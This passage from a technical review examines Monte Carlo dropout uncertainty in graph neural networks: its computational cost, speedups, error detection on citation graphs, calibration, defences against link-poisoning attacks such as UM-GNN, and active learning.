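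The Graph Posterior Network needs only one pass, but that pass takes longer because it evaluates a separate density model for every class. In Stadler and colleagues' measurements, the network took three to seven times as long as APPNP, the ordinary graph network on which they based it, though they call this overhead small. It took about as long as three to eight dropout passes, which made it 1.3 to 3.4 times as fast as dropout with ten passes. It would be 13 to 34 times as fast as dropout with 100 passes, but no faster than dropout with three.

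Training costs differ more. An ensemble of ten takes ten times as long to train as one network, while dropout adds no training time if the network already uses it in training. *GraphPPD* (2025) proposes a single model, instead of an ensemble, for classifying whole graphs. With one type of graph network, this model took 39.5% less time to train on average than ensembles just large enough to have more parameters. The Graph Posterior Network trained faster than the GCN on five of the eight graphs but took seven times as long on OGBN-Arxiv. GKDE-GCN took almost 17 hours to train on that graph, because the work of computing distances between nodes grows with the square of the graph's size.

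If the user scores a fixed graph once, the extra passes hardly matter. Ten passes took 0.05% of the training time on CoraML and 0.2% on OGBN-Arxiv, and even 100 passes would take about 2% on the larger graph. The extra time becomes important when scoring is repeated, for example after every change to the graph or at every step of a program that generates molecules.

### Scoring one new node

The figure of 3.8 microseconds per paper applies only when the network scores the whole graph, because each pass computes a paper's hidden vector once and all its neighbours use it. To score one new paper, the network still needs the papers around it, and their number grows with each layer.

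Papers in OGBN-Arxiv have about 14 links on average. If every paper had exactly 14 and no two shared a neighbour, a three-layer network would need

1 + 14 + 14·13 + 14·13² = 2,563

papers for one prediction. Shared neighbours lower this number, but widely cited papers raise it, because they turn up often as neighbours.

For a single paper, summing over the links before multiplying by W takes less computation. Each pass then needs about 7.5 million weight multiplications, which is about 70 times the paper's share of a full pass over OGBN-Arxiv but only 1/2,500 of the full pass itself. Even 100 passes for one new paper therefore need far fewer multiplications than one full pass. Full passes become the better choice when thousands of new papers arrive together.

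The user has to look up the surrounding papers only once, since all T passes can use the same part of the graph. But if the passes get their randomness from sampling neighbours, each pass needs a new sample and the lookup has to be repeated. Passes can get their randomness this way in Hamilton and colleagues' inductive method, which samples a fixed number of neighbours per node to limit how fast the neighbourhood grows.

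### Running many masks at once

The passes do not depend on each other, so a graphics card can run several at once. For example, the network can run once over several unconnected copies of the graph, with separate masks for each copy. The samples follow the same distribution as in separate passes, so this does not change the estimate.

Running many copies at once takes more memory. At four bytes per number, one hidden layer for OGBN-Arxiv takes 173 MB per copy, so 100 copies would take 17 GB, more than the 11 GB on a GTX 1080 Ti. The user can instead run ten copies at a time and keep only running sums between batches.

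Running copies together saves time only if a single pass leaves part of the GPU idle, which is likely on small graphs. PubMed has 6.6 times as many papers as CoraML, but an ordinary pass took 2.70 ms on PubMed and 2.55 ms on CoraML, so starting the computation probably took up much of that time.

Wan and colleagues measured the effect for their molecule generator in 2026. They used an RTX A6000, a card from 2020, and processed 64 molecules together, each with at most 29 atoms. The times below are for one step of the generator, with EDM, a graph network, or RADM, a transformer:

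| Passes per step | EDM | RADM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.3 ms | 24.3 ms |
| 5 | 79.7 ms | 25.5 ms |
| 10 | 81.5 ms | 30.1 ms |
| 20 | 88.2 ms | 44.7 ms |
| 30 | 99.5 ms | 61.4 ms |

Ten times as many passes took 26% more time with EDM and 2.5 times as long with RADM. Wan and colleagues attribute the small increases to parallel processing and report that beyond ten passes, the time grows roughly in proportion to the added passes. They also cite earlier work in which masks near the output were enough. If they also placed their own masks there, part of the saving came from running most of the network only once per step.

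These molecular graphs are tiny compared with a citation graph. A full pass over OGBN-Arxiv probably uses much more of a GPU's capacity, so running several passes at once would save less time.

Dropout sampling is also fast in small networks outside the graph literature. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) reports that 50 dropout samples for each of 225 simulated particle paths took less than 400 ms in total. Dropout had the lowest overhead of the three uncertainty methods compared, provided the model was already trained with dropout.

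### Computing the early layers once

If the first dropout mask comes after the first layer, that layer's output is the same in every pass, so the network needs to compute it only once. Kipf and Welling's GCN also masks the input words, so its first layer's output changes with each pass and can't be reused. To make reuse possible, a user could train a network with masks on the hidden units alone.

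The saving would be large on CoraML, where the first layer accounts for 553 of the 555 million multiplications. Each further pass would need only the second layer, which takes 1.5 million, so a hundred passes would take 26% more multiplications than one. If the code skips zeros, the first layer already takes far fewer multiplications, and 100 passes would need the same number as 13 full passes.

On OGBN-Arxiv, applying dropout masks only before the last layer would leave 9% of the multiplications to repeat in each pass, so 100 passes would need about as many multiplications as ten full passes. The saving in time would be smaller if most of the time goes to starting each computation.

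The user has to train the network with the same masks, so switching off the input masks of an existing network is not enough.

Masking whole feature columns allows some reuse even in the input layer. If every node loses the same features, then

Â(H diag(z))W = (ÂH) diag(z)W,

and ÂH is the same in every pass. On OGBN-Arxiv, this would remove 46% of the multiplications over links from each pass after the first. It gives no such benefit in later layers, where H itself changes between passes. With standard dropout each node has its own mask, so the layer has to add up over the links again each time.

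### Why DropEdge rules out most reuse

DropEdge removes different links in each pass, which changes the graph that every layer uses. The first layer then gives each paper a different hidden row, so the network has to compute the second layer again in each pass.

The passes can share only one product, HW in the first layer. That layer computes norm(A ⊙ Z)(HW), and HW does not involve the links, so a network that masks links but no features can compute it once for all passes. HW accounts for nearly all of the multiplications on CoraML and 28% on OGBN-Arxiv. The DropEdge network that Stadler and colleagues tested removed half the features as well as half the links, so its HW changed from pass to pass.

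If each layer draws its own edge mask, the user can also train and run the network with DropEdge in the last layer only. The outputs of the earlier layers then stay the same across passes, but the passes no longer measure how much those layers depend on the missing edges.

### What late masks fail to measure

Moving the masks towards the output changes what the spread measures. If the unmasked layers give an unfamiliar paper and its neighbours nearly the same rows as a familiar paper and its neighbours, later masks will produce nearly the same spread for both papers, however many passes the user runs.

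Foong and colleagues' theorem also applies to the fast two-layer GCN with masks only on its hidden units, so the spread of its outputs cannot widen in the gaps between groups of training papers. The theorem does not apply when the input is masked, but each pass is then slow.

Wan and colleagues compared dropout on graphs with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights of the last layer and leaves the others fixed. Of the molecules generated with EDM, 82.0% were stable without any correction, 82.9% with the Laplace approximation and 87.2% with dropout. They conclude that uncertainty in the last layer captures only part of the relevant uncertainty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of mask position, though, because the Laplace approximation also treats the output as a linear function of the weights, which dropout does not.

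Another way to share the early layers is to train several output layers on top of one network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) compared one such method, a "repulsive last-layer ensemble", with Monte Carlo dropout and full ensembles. An extra term in training pushes the output layers to disagree. This method gave the fastest predictions of all those tested, and it can be added to a network that is already trained. The tests targeted small embedded processors rather than graphs. Like late masks, the output layers all depend on the same early layers, so they can't separate inputs that those layers fail to distinguish.

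### Stopping early for clear nodes

Many nodes get nearly the same prediction in every pass, so running 100 passes for them seems wasteful. One could run ten passes for every node and continue only for those whose predictions vary more. If 90% of nodes stop after ten passes and the rest get 100, the average is 19 passes per node.

For new nodes that arrive one at a time, this saves about four fifths of the work. On a whole graph it may save almost nothing, because predicting a doubtful node still requires its neighbours. CoraML papers have about 5.4 links on average, so a two-layer network uses about 31 papers for each prediction. If 5% of the papers are doubtful, their neighbourhoods add up to more than 4,600 papers, though the graph has only 2,995. Many of these will be repeats, especially if doubtful papers cite each other, but the passes may still have to process a large part of the graph.

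Early stopping also changes the estimate. Suppose sampling stops when the first ten passes all predict the same class. For a node whose prediction changes in 10% of passes, this has a 35% chance of happening, and the recorded spread will then be too low. The chance is higher when changes are rarer, so the rule tends to miss nodes whose predictions change strongly under only a few masks.

The unequal numbers of passes cause a smaller error. Estimates of mutual information are too low on average when there are few passes, so the nodes that stopped early look slightly more certain than they should. Christensen and colleagues' jackknife correction would remove most of this difference, but it cannot recover a rare change of class that the first ten passes never produced.

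### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo comes from simulations with a fast, inaccurate version and a slow, accurate one. The user runs the fast version many times, then runs both versions together a few times to estimate the fast version's error. Pim and Pryer apply this to dropout by treating an average of a few passes as the fast version and an average of many passes as the slow one.

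Let Y_T be the average prediction of T passes. With levels of 4, 8 and 16 passes, the estimate is

mean of M₀ values of Y₄ + mean of M₁ values of (Y₈ − Y₄) + mean of M₂ values of (Y₁₆ − Y₈).

M₀, M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of times each part is repeated. In each difference, the average over more passes includes the passes used in the other average. This keeps the two averages close, so their difference varies less than it would with separate passes. Pim and Pryer use the same construction for the variance between passes and derive how to divide a fixed number of passes among the levels.

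Y₄ and Y₁₆ have the same expected value, as Pim and Pryer note, but Y₄ is noisier. The differences therefore have an expected value of zero and correct no bias. Together, the three terms are a weighted average of independent passes. Such an average has the lowest variance when all the weights are equal, so a plain average of the same passes is at least as accurate.

With 1,000 passes on the levels 4, 8 and 16, the best division under Pim and Pryer's formula gives the mean a sampling variance 5.8 times that of a plain average. The formula treats the three terms as independent, although their algorithm reuses passes between levels. Accounting for this reuse lowers the factor to 2.2, but some passes then get zero or negative weight. The ordinary sample variance over all passes is also the better choice for estimating the variance between passes, because no other estimator that is unbiased for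 every distribution has a lower sampling variance.

Pim and Pryer tested the multilevel method on networks that solve differential equations. They report gains over ordinary dropout sampling for the same amount of computation. But their experiments with fixed computation compare different ways of dividing 1,000 passes among the levels. They don't compare the multilevel estimate with a plain average of 1,000 passes.

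The multilevel idea could still help if the faster passes saved time in another way. Pim and Pryer mention networks of different resolution as a possible hierarchy but do not develop it. On a graph, the faster passes could sample a few neighbours per node, while the slower ones use all of them. The two kinds of pass would have different expected values, so the differences between them would have a bias to correct.

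### Spreading the passes over several processors

Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, divide the samples equally among several graphics cards. Each card holds a full copy of the network, loads the same data and draws its own random numbers.

The reported timings are from training. For an image classifier with random weights, the time stayed almost constant as the number of samples and the number of accelerator cards rose together from 1 to 16. A weather model with more than 200 million parameters kept over 90% of its efficiency on up to four cards and 80% on eight.

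The test with Monte Carlo dropout went less well. It used a network with two hidden layers of 128 units to predict electricity consumption in Germany. Efficiency fell sharply beyond four cards because exchanging results took too long relative to the small amount of computation. Özdemir and colleagues advise against splitting the work across cards for very small networks, and the GCN for CoraML is small too.

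Scoring needs less communication than training because the cards do not have to exchange gradients. For OGBN-Arxiv, each card would send a sum of probabilities for each of the 40 classes for each of the 169,343 papers, about 27 MB, and another 27 MB for the sums of squared probabilities. The combined estimate is the same as from a single card, provided each card uses a different random seed so that the cards do not repeat each other's masks. The user also has to combine the sums, because averaging the standard deviations from separate cards gives a wrong result, as Özdemir and colleagues point out.

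Several cards shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computation. Each of them also needs enough memory for the whole graph.

### Calculating the spread instead of sampling it

The noise from random masks has a known mean and variance, so a network could in principle pass these two numbers from layer to layer and skip the sampling. For one GCN layer with standard dropout, the calculation is exact up to the activation function. If the layer divides the surviving values by 1 − p, the masks leave the mean at ÂHW, and the variance is

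p/(1 − p) · Â²H²W²,

where each square applies to the single entries of a matrix. In the simplified layer from earlier, with a plain average over d equal neighbours, this gives the same h²p/((1 − p)d) as before. The variance takes about as many multiplications as the layer itself, so both numbers together cost about as much as two passes.

The probabilistic forward pass, an existing method that Klein applies to Bayesian networks with Gaussian weights, treats every value in the network as Gaussian. It begins approximating at the activation functions, replacing each output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Klein's implementation for embedded processors was several orders of magnitude faster than straightforward sampling. Replacing T sampling passes with one can speed up the computation by at most a factor of T, so part of this gain must come from the specially optimised code.

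A graph complicates the second layer because the hidden values of neighbouring nodes can vary together. Two papers that cite the same third paper, for example, both depend on its masked words. For any one hidden unit, this covariance is never negative, because masking a word changes the unit's value in the same direction for both papers. A method that treats neighbours as independent therefore understates how much the unit's sum over neighbours varies. Tracking the covariances would correct this, but there is one for every pair of nodes with a common neighbour, and for every pair of hidden units.

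The Gaussian assumption also hides rare events. If 2% of masks move a node to another class, its scores may have two separate peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. There is also no exact formula for the average softmax probability of a class when the scores are Gaussian. The user can instead draw random scores for each node and average the resulting softmax probabilities, which takes little compute because it does not involve the rest of the network.

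### Training one network to imitate the average

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the average probabilities from T passes of the original network. The student then needs only one pass per prediction.

A student trained on the average of the passes can reproduce predictive entropy but not mutual information. Nodes B and C from the previous section have the same average, although only C's passes disagree, so the student should give both the same output. To distinguish them, it would need a second output trained to predict how much the passes disagree.

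Distillation saves no time on a fixed graph, because the passes that produce the student's targets already give the scores for every node. Training the student would also take much longer than running those passes. On CoraML, one training run takes as long as about 19,000 dropout passes.

The method could save time on a stream of new papers, but these are the hardest case for the student. It is trained on how the passes disagree on papers from the original graph, and this training does not determine what it predicts for a paper from an unknown subfield. Results with other kinds of teacher networks on graphs are mixed. GKDE-GCN is normally trained partly with a teacher network, but Stadler and colleagues left the teacher out on OGBN-Arxiv because it made the results worse.

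## Finding misclassified nodes

Researchers test whether an uncertainty score can find a network's errors by scoring nodes whose labels they withheld from training and checking whether the misclassified nodes tend to score higher than the correctly classified ones. Every class has training labels in this test, so none of the errors come from an unknown class.

Cora's standard test set has 1,000 papers, and a GCN with an accuracy of 81.5% misclassifies 185 of them. Checking 100 papers picked at random would find 18.5 errors on average. If an uncertainty score ranked every misclassified paper above every correctly classified one, checking the 100 most uncertain papers would find 100 errors and leave 85.

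### Dropout against one ordinary pass

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, ran this test on three citation graphs, two graphs of Amazon products and a graph of physicists who write papers together. They trained GCNs on 20 nodes per class and tested them on 1,000. For Monte Carlo dropout they used 100 passes and a dropout rate of 0.5. On the citation graphs they averaged the results over 50 random draws of test nodes. The AUROCs were:

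| Graph | Ordinary pass, entropy | Dropout, predictive entropy | Dropout, expected entropy | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% | 76.9% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| CiteSeer | 71.4% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| PubMed | 68.5% | 67.2% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Amazon Photo | 86.8% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Amazon Computers | 81.7% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.7% | 87.7% | 87.6% | 84.1% |

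One ordinary pass detected errors better than 100 dropout passes on all six graphs, with an AUROC 1.0 to 2.7 points higher than that of predictive entropy. Mutual information ranked last on every graph. In a single test with 185 errors among 1,000 papers, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over many draws makes the figures steadier, but Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error. The agreement across all six graphs is therefore stronger evidence than the gap on any one of them.

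Their AUPRs look much higher, at 94.1% for the ordinary pass on Cora and 93.6% for predictive entropy from dropout. These figures only make sense if correct predictions are the positive cases, which puts the chance level at about 81%. If errors were the positive cases, an AUPR of 94% would require nearly all of them to be at the top of the list, and the AUROC would be far above 80%. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) counts errors as the positive cases, so its AUPRs are not comparable with Zhao and colleagues'.

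Zhao and colleagues also tested a GCN that combined dropout with DropEdge. Its predictive entropy scored about the same as before, 76.6% on Cora and 71.1% on CiteSeer, but its mutual information dropped to 56.1% and 51.2%, which is close to chance. This is surprising, because a paper between two subfields often has neighbours in both, and removing some of them should change the model's prediction for that paper.

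### What the gaps mean for a reviewer

To translate AUROCs into errors found, suppose that the scores of the 185 misclassified Cora papers and the 815 others follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their means then follows from the AUROC, and so does the number of errors at each point in the list:

| Ranking | AUROC | Errors found in 100 checks | Checks needed to find half the errors |
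|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 19 | 500 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 66.7% | 38 | 310 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 76.9% | 54 | 210 |
| Ordinary pass, entropy | 79.6% | 59 | 190 |

Any of these scores is much better than random checking. The librarian finds 16 fewer errors per 100 checks with mutual information than with predictive entropy, while the choice between dropout and an ordinary pass changes the number found by about 5.

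### Eight graphs and ten passes

The ordinary pass did not keep its lead in a second comparison. Stadler and colleagues trained on 5% of the nodes and tested on 80%, with ten random splits and ten sets of starting weights for most graphs. They ran ten dropout passes, with a dropout rate of 0.8 on every graph except OGBN-Arxiv. Their main score was one minus the highest mean probability, and they used the variance between passes to measure disagreement. The AUROCs for finding errors were:

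| Graph | Ordinary pass | Dropout, mean prediction | Dropout, variance | Ensemble, mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 81.1% |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 74.8% | 64.1% | 74.4% |
| PubMed | 81.2% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Amazon Computers | 82.1% | 82.7% | 72.0% | 82.1% |
| Amazon Photos | 87.9% | 89.5% | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Coauthor CS | 89.5% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
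| Coauthor Physics | 92.9% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 77.9% | 78.1% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The mean dropout prediction beat the ordinary pass on five graphs and lost on three. Its advantage averaged 0.1 points and ranged from −1.0 on Coauthor CS to 1.6 on Amazon Photos. The two studies differ in their scores, dropout rates, data splits and numbers of passes, so it is hard to tell why dropout did worse in the earlier one. The extra passes did not bring a reliable gain in either study.

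Variance did worse than the mean prediction on every graph, by 2 to 16 points. Ten passes give a noisy estimate of variance, which probably explains part of this gap, but it cannot explain all of it because mutual information also came last in the 2020 study, which used 100 passes. The dropout masks are not the only cause either, since using the variance between the ensemble's ten networks also identified fewer errors than using their mean prediction on all eight graphs.

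Stadler and colleagues' own single-pass method, the Graph Posterior Network, did not solve the problem of finding misclassified nodes either. When nodes were ranked by its highest class probability, it beat the ordinary GCN on three graphs, by at most 1.3 points, and lost on five, by up to 3.7. On CoraML, changing the network helped more than sampling did, and the best result, 83.6%, came from one ordinary pass of APPNP, the graph network their method builds on.

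### Why ambiguity finds more errors than disagreement

If a network's probabilities are exactly right, a paper whose highest class probability is 60% is misclassified 40% of the time, whether or not its dropout passes agree. In that case, ranking papers by one minus the highest probability finds errors as well as any method can. Disagreement between passes can help only where the probabilities are inaccurate.

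Many errors occur at the boundary between two classes, where the network may have plenty of evidence for both. For example, the network will misclassify about half of the papers that, like the earlier example, fall between probabilistic methods and neural networks, but the mutual information for these papers is close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that describes each node's class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. As evidence split equally among the classes grows without limit, expected entropy approaches its maximum and mutual information approaches zero. With two classes and 49 units of evidence for each, expected entropy is 99.3% of the maximum entropy and mutual information is 0.7% of it.

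Mutual information still does better than chance in most tests, and the approximation from the section on scores suggests why. With two classes and a small spread, it becomes

mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p)s²,

where p is the mean probability of one class and s is the standard deviation, over the passes, of the gap between the two class scores. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so mutual information contains a measure of ambiguity. But it multiplies this by s², which depends partly on how many neighbours a node has.

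In the simplified layer described earlier, s² is 25 times as large for a paper with 4 neighbours as for one with 100. The ambiguity factor varies much less, from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to 0.09 at 90%. A paper with 4 neighbours and a probability of 90% therefore has nine times the mutual information of a paper with 100 neighbours and a probability of 50%, although the second paper is much more likely to be misclassified. Luo and colleagues found that real papers with few links do have higher error rates, so s² is of some use for finding errors, but it can distort the ranking badly, as it does in this example.

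Disagreement between passes can also help find errors. On Cora and CiteSeer, predictive entropy, which adds mutual information to expected entropy, was about 3 points better at finding errors than expected entropy alone. The gain may come from nodes like C in the earlier example, whose passes confidently predict different classes. On the other four graphs, the two measures performed within 0.1 points of each other.

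Later papers mostly divide their tests in this way. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* uses aleatoric uncertainty to rank possible errors and the epistemic score for unfamiliar nodes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) considers both kinds of score and extends the work to graphs where neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) add a new epistemic score to an already trained network, but measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the ordinary prediction, which needs only one pass.

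### Dissonance: conflict between pieces of evidence

Entropy is high when the evidence conflicts, but also when there is little evidence of any kind. Zhao and colleagues got their best results with a score for conflict alone, called dissonance. Their model, GKDE-GCN, replaces the softmax with an activation that gives each class c an amount of evidence e_c, which is zero or more. With C classes, the belief in a class is

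b_c = e_c / S, where S = C + the total evidence.

The beliefs add up to less than 1, and the remainder, C/S, measures how much evidence is missing. Dissonance compares the beliefs in pairs:

dissonance = Σᵢ bᵢ · [Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ · Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ)] / [Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ],

with Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ).

The balance, Bal, is 1 for two equal beliefs and 0 if one of them is zero. When only two classes have any evidence, the formula reduces to twice the smaller belief. Two papers with seven possible subfields show the difference from entropy:

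| | Paper X | Paper Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the two leading subfields | 10 and 8 | 4 and 1 |
| Beliefs | 0.40 and 0.32 | 0.33 and 0.08 |
| Probabilities | 44% and 36% | 42% and 17% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| Dissonance | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Paper Y has higher entropy because the model spreads the probability for which it has no evidence over all seven subfields, but paper X has higher dissonance. Someone looking for errors would probably rather check X, because two subfields are nearly tied there, while the little evidence for Y mostly supports one subfield.

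In Zhao and colleagues' tests, dissonance reached an AUROC of 82.4% on Cora and 74.0% on CiteSeer. It beat the ordinary GCN's entropy on all six graphs, by 2.5 to 6.1 points on every graph but PubMed. On PubMed, the ordinary GCN scored 68.5%, and the paper gives two values for the same dissonance model, 73.3% and 69.9%, so the lead was either 4.8 or 1.4 points. Under the same assumptions as before, an AUROC of 82.4% on Cora means finding 64 errors in the first 100 checks, 5 more than with the ordinary pass.

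Dropout contributed little to this result. Zhao and colleagues built their model up in steps and tested each version on Cora:

| Version of the model | Dissonance, AUROC on Cora |
|---|---|
| Evidence outputs, one pass | 81.5% |
| With dropout sampling | 81.4% |
| With a teacher network as well | 82.5% |
| With distances to labelled nodes as well | 82.4% |

On the other graphs with a reported comparison, adding dropout sampling changed the AUROC by +0.2 points (CiteSeer), −1.4 (PubMed) and +1.5 (Coauthor Physics). A user can therefore get most of the benefit of dissonance from a single pass, but first has to train a network with evidence outputs. Stadler and colleagues scored GKDE-GCN by its highest probability and its total evidence, so their tests do not check the advantage of dissonance.

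### Better ranking, more errors

A model with a higher AUROC can still leave more errors after its predictions are checked. On Amazon Photo, the version of Zhao and colleagues' model with dropout but without the teacher and the distances had an AUROC of 93.6% for dissonance, compared with 89.3% for the complete model. But this reduced version classified only 81.0% of the products correctly, while the complete model classified 92.0% correctly. Per 1,000 products, that is 190 errors for the reduced version and 80 for the complete model. Even if 100 checks of the reduced version's predictions each found an error, 90 errors would remain, more than the complete model made before any checks.

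A weak network's errors may even be easier to pick out, because it also gets clear cases wrong for reasons that show up in its scores. The AUROC is therefore most useful for comparing scores from the same network, or from networks with nearly the same accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary and dropout GCNs differed by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on five of the six graphs, but on Amazon Computers the ordinary GCN was 3 points more accurate.

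The number of errors to find has also fallen since these tests from 2020 and 2021. Luo and colleagues' better-tuned GCN misclassifies about 148 of Cora's 1,000 test papers. We can't tell from the earlier tests whether the remaining errors are harder to rank.

### What averaging does to calibration

A librarian who checks the 100 papers with the least certain classifications only needs the model to rank papers well by uncertainty. If the librarian instead checks every paper classified with less than 80% confidence, the model also needs to be well calibrated, or the list may be far too long or too short.

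A network can rank its errors well without being well calibrated. On CoraML, Stadler and colleagues' Graph Posterior Network ranked errors about as well as an ordinary GCN, with an AUROC of 81.2% compared with 81.0%. Its calibration error was 12.8% in a test on validation data, while the GCN's was 8.0% in the main tests.

Averaging dropout passes tends to lower confidence. The highest probability after averaging can never exceed the average of the highest probabilities in the single passes, and it is lower whenever the passes favour different classes. Confidence can also fall when no pass favours another class. In the earlier example, passes of 99% and 50% average to 74.5%, while an ordinary pass that gives the mean of their scores would have a confidence of 91%. The predicted class is the same, but averaging moves the paper below the 80% threshold.

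Averaging helps if such predictions are right about 75% of the time, because it corrects the ordinary pass's overconfidence. If they are right 91% of the time, the ordinary pass was already well calibrated, and averaging makes the prediction about 16 points too cautious. Fuchsgruber and colleagues note that earlier studies found graph networks under-confident on data like the training data, and Huang and colleagues found the same on Cora. For those networks, averaging will probably increase the calibration error unless it also raises accuracy, and the librarian will get a longer list to check.

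Temperature scaling can correct much of this miscalibration after the dropout passes, as it did for Teixeira and colleagues' averaged predictions on CiteSeer. With two classes, it doesn't change how the papers rank by confidence, so it shortens the list of papers to check, but checking the same number of papers finds no more errors than before.

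## Other uses: poisoned graphs, choosing nodes to label, and molecules

Researchers have also used uncertainty scores from dropout to limit the damage from false links, to choose which nodes a person should label next, and to judge predictions about whole molecules.

### How false links do damage

A GCN averages over every link in the graph, so an attacker can alter its predictions by adding or deleting links, without changing any words or labels. Poisoning attacks make these changes before training, and evasion attacks make them afterwards.

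During training, the false links in a poisoned graph mix words from other subfields into the rows of labelled papers, and the weights adapt to these mixtures. The same links also distort the rows of the test papers. Even random links are harmful, because two Cora papers picked at random share a subfield only about 18% of the time. Adding enough random links to double the total lowers the homophily ratio from 0.81 to about 0.50.

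An attacker with a single target needs far fewer links. Suppose a paper has four neighbours, all from its own subfield, and the attacker adds four from another. If the layer takes a plain average over the paper and its neighbours, papers from the wrong subfield make up 4/9 of the result. A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links, so the attacker can gain more influence by choosing those papers.

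### A second network that ignores the links

UM-GNN, proposed in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, trains two networks together. The first is an ordinary two-layer GCN, which learns from the labels. The second uses only the words in each paper and learns to reproduce the GCN's predictions for all papers, labelled or not. After training, only the second network classifies papers, so later changes to the links have no effect.

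The second network learns to copy the GCN, and how much each paper counts depends on the entropy of the GCN's average prediction across dropout passes. False links should make the GCN uncertain, so the second network should learn less from papers with high entropy.

The published formula instead makes each paper's weight proportional to 1 plus its entropy, so the most uncertain papers count most. This may be a misprint, since the text describes the opposite order. Either way, the scores have a limited effect. With seven subfields, the entropy cannot exceed log 7, or about 1.95, so the largest weight is less than three times the smallest.

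UM-GNN also averages the class scores before the softmax rather than the probabilities after it. Averaging scores can hide disagreement between passes. In the earlier example, where two passes give a class 99% and 50%, the entropy is 0.31 with averaged scores and 0.57 with averaged probabilities.

The tests used Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The rivals were an ordinary GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and RGCN, a GCN designed to resist attacks. Four of the attacks aimed to lower accuracy on the whole graph:

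| Attack | Method | Changes, as a share of all links | UM-GNN's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adds links between random papers | 10–100% | 5–10 points |
| DICE | Deletes links within subfields and adds links between them | 10–100% | Up to about 15 points |
| Mettack | Chooses the changes that do most damage after retraining | 1–10% | 3–5 points |
| PGD | Chooses changes with the gradients of a similar GCN | 1–10% | 1–2 points |

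The last two attacks took too much computation for PubMed, so those results cover only the two smaller graphs.

A fifth attack, FGA, targeted 100 papers that a GCN had classified correctly. For each one, the attacker could make as many changes as the paper had links. The numbers of misclassified papers were:

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78 | 73 |
| GAT | 71 | 74 |
| RGCN | 73 | 76 |
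| UM-GNN | 21 | 23 |

This is a large improvement, but dropout may have contributed little to it. All three competing methods still use the poisoned links when they classify a paper, and UM-GNN does not. A network trained on words alone would also be unaffected by any of the five attacks, although such a network reached only 55.1% accuracy on Cora in Kipf and Welling's tests. The comparison does not include one. It also leaves out a version of UM-GNN that gives all papers equal weight, which would be needed to measure what the dropout scores add.

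### Manipulating the scores

None of the five attacks was designed to beat the whole defence. PGD came closest, because it used a GCN with the same architecture as UM-GNN's first network, and UM-GNN's advantage was smallest against it. An attacker who knew how UM-GNN works would try to make the GCN both wrong and confident, so that the second network would learn its errors with the weight meant for reliable predictions.

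Dropout does not prevent this, because its scores depend on the same links as the predictions. If the attacker connects a paper to many papers from one other subfield, the GCN may assign it to that subfield with high probability under nearly every mask, which makes the entropy low. Added links also reduce the spread directly. In the simplified layer from earlier, going from 4 to 8 neighbours lowers the noise by 29%, whether the new links are true or false.

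An attacker could also raise the uncertainty scores of correctly classified papers by linking them to a mixture of subfields, and a librarian who checks the most uncertain papers would then waste time on them. These possibilities follow from how the scores work, but UM-GNN's tests measured the accuracy of its predictions, not whether poisoned papers received high uncertainty scores.

### Choosing which nodes to label

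Active learning uses a model to choose which examples a person should label next. Epistemic uncertainty seems the right basis for that choice, since it is the part of the model's uncertainty that more labels can reduce.

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs*, tested this idea on three citation graphs and two graphs of Amazon products. They began with one labelled node per class, then repeatedly chose a node, added its label and retrained the network from scratch. They bought four labels per class in this way. For dropout they used a GCN with a rate of 0.1 and chose the node with the highest variance between passes in the probability of its predicted class. They also tried choosing the node with the lowest mean confidence. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the whole labelling process:

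| Graph | Dropout GCN, random choice | Dropout GCN, variance | Dropout GCN, low confidence | Ensemble, random choice | Ensemble, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 64.9% | 59.2% | 63.7% | 63.9% | 63.5% |
| CiteSeer | 81.9% | 78.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| PubMed | 58.3% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| Amazon Photos | 80.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Amazon Computers | 68.1% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 72.6% | 68.4% |

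Choosing nodes by dropout variance did worse than random choice on four graphs and about the same on PubMed, where the difference of 0.4 points was far smaller than the variation between runs. On Amazon Computers, its accuracy was 17 points lower than random choice's on average, and 55.1% against 75.9% at the end of labelling. Choosing by the variance between separately trained networks worked better and beat random choice on three graphs, but it also failed on Amazon Computers.

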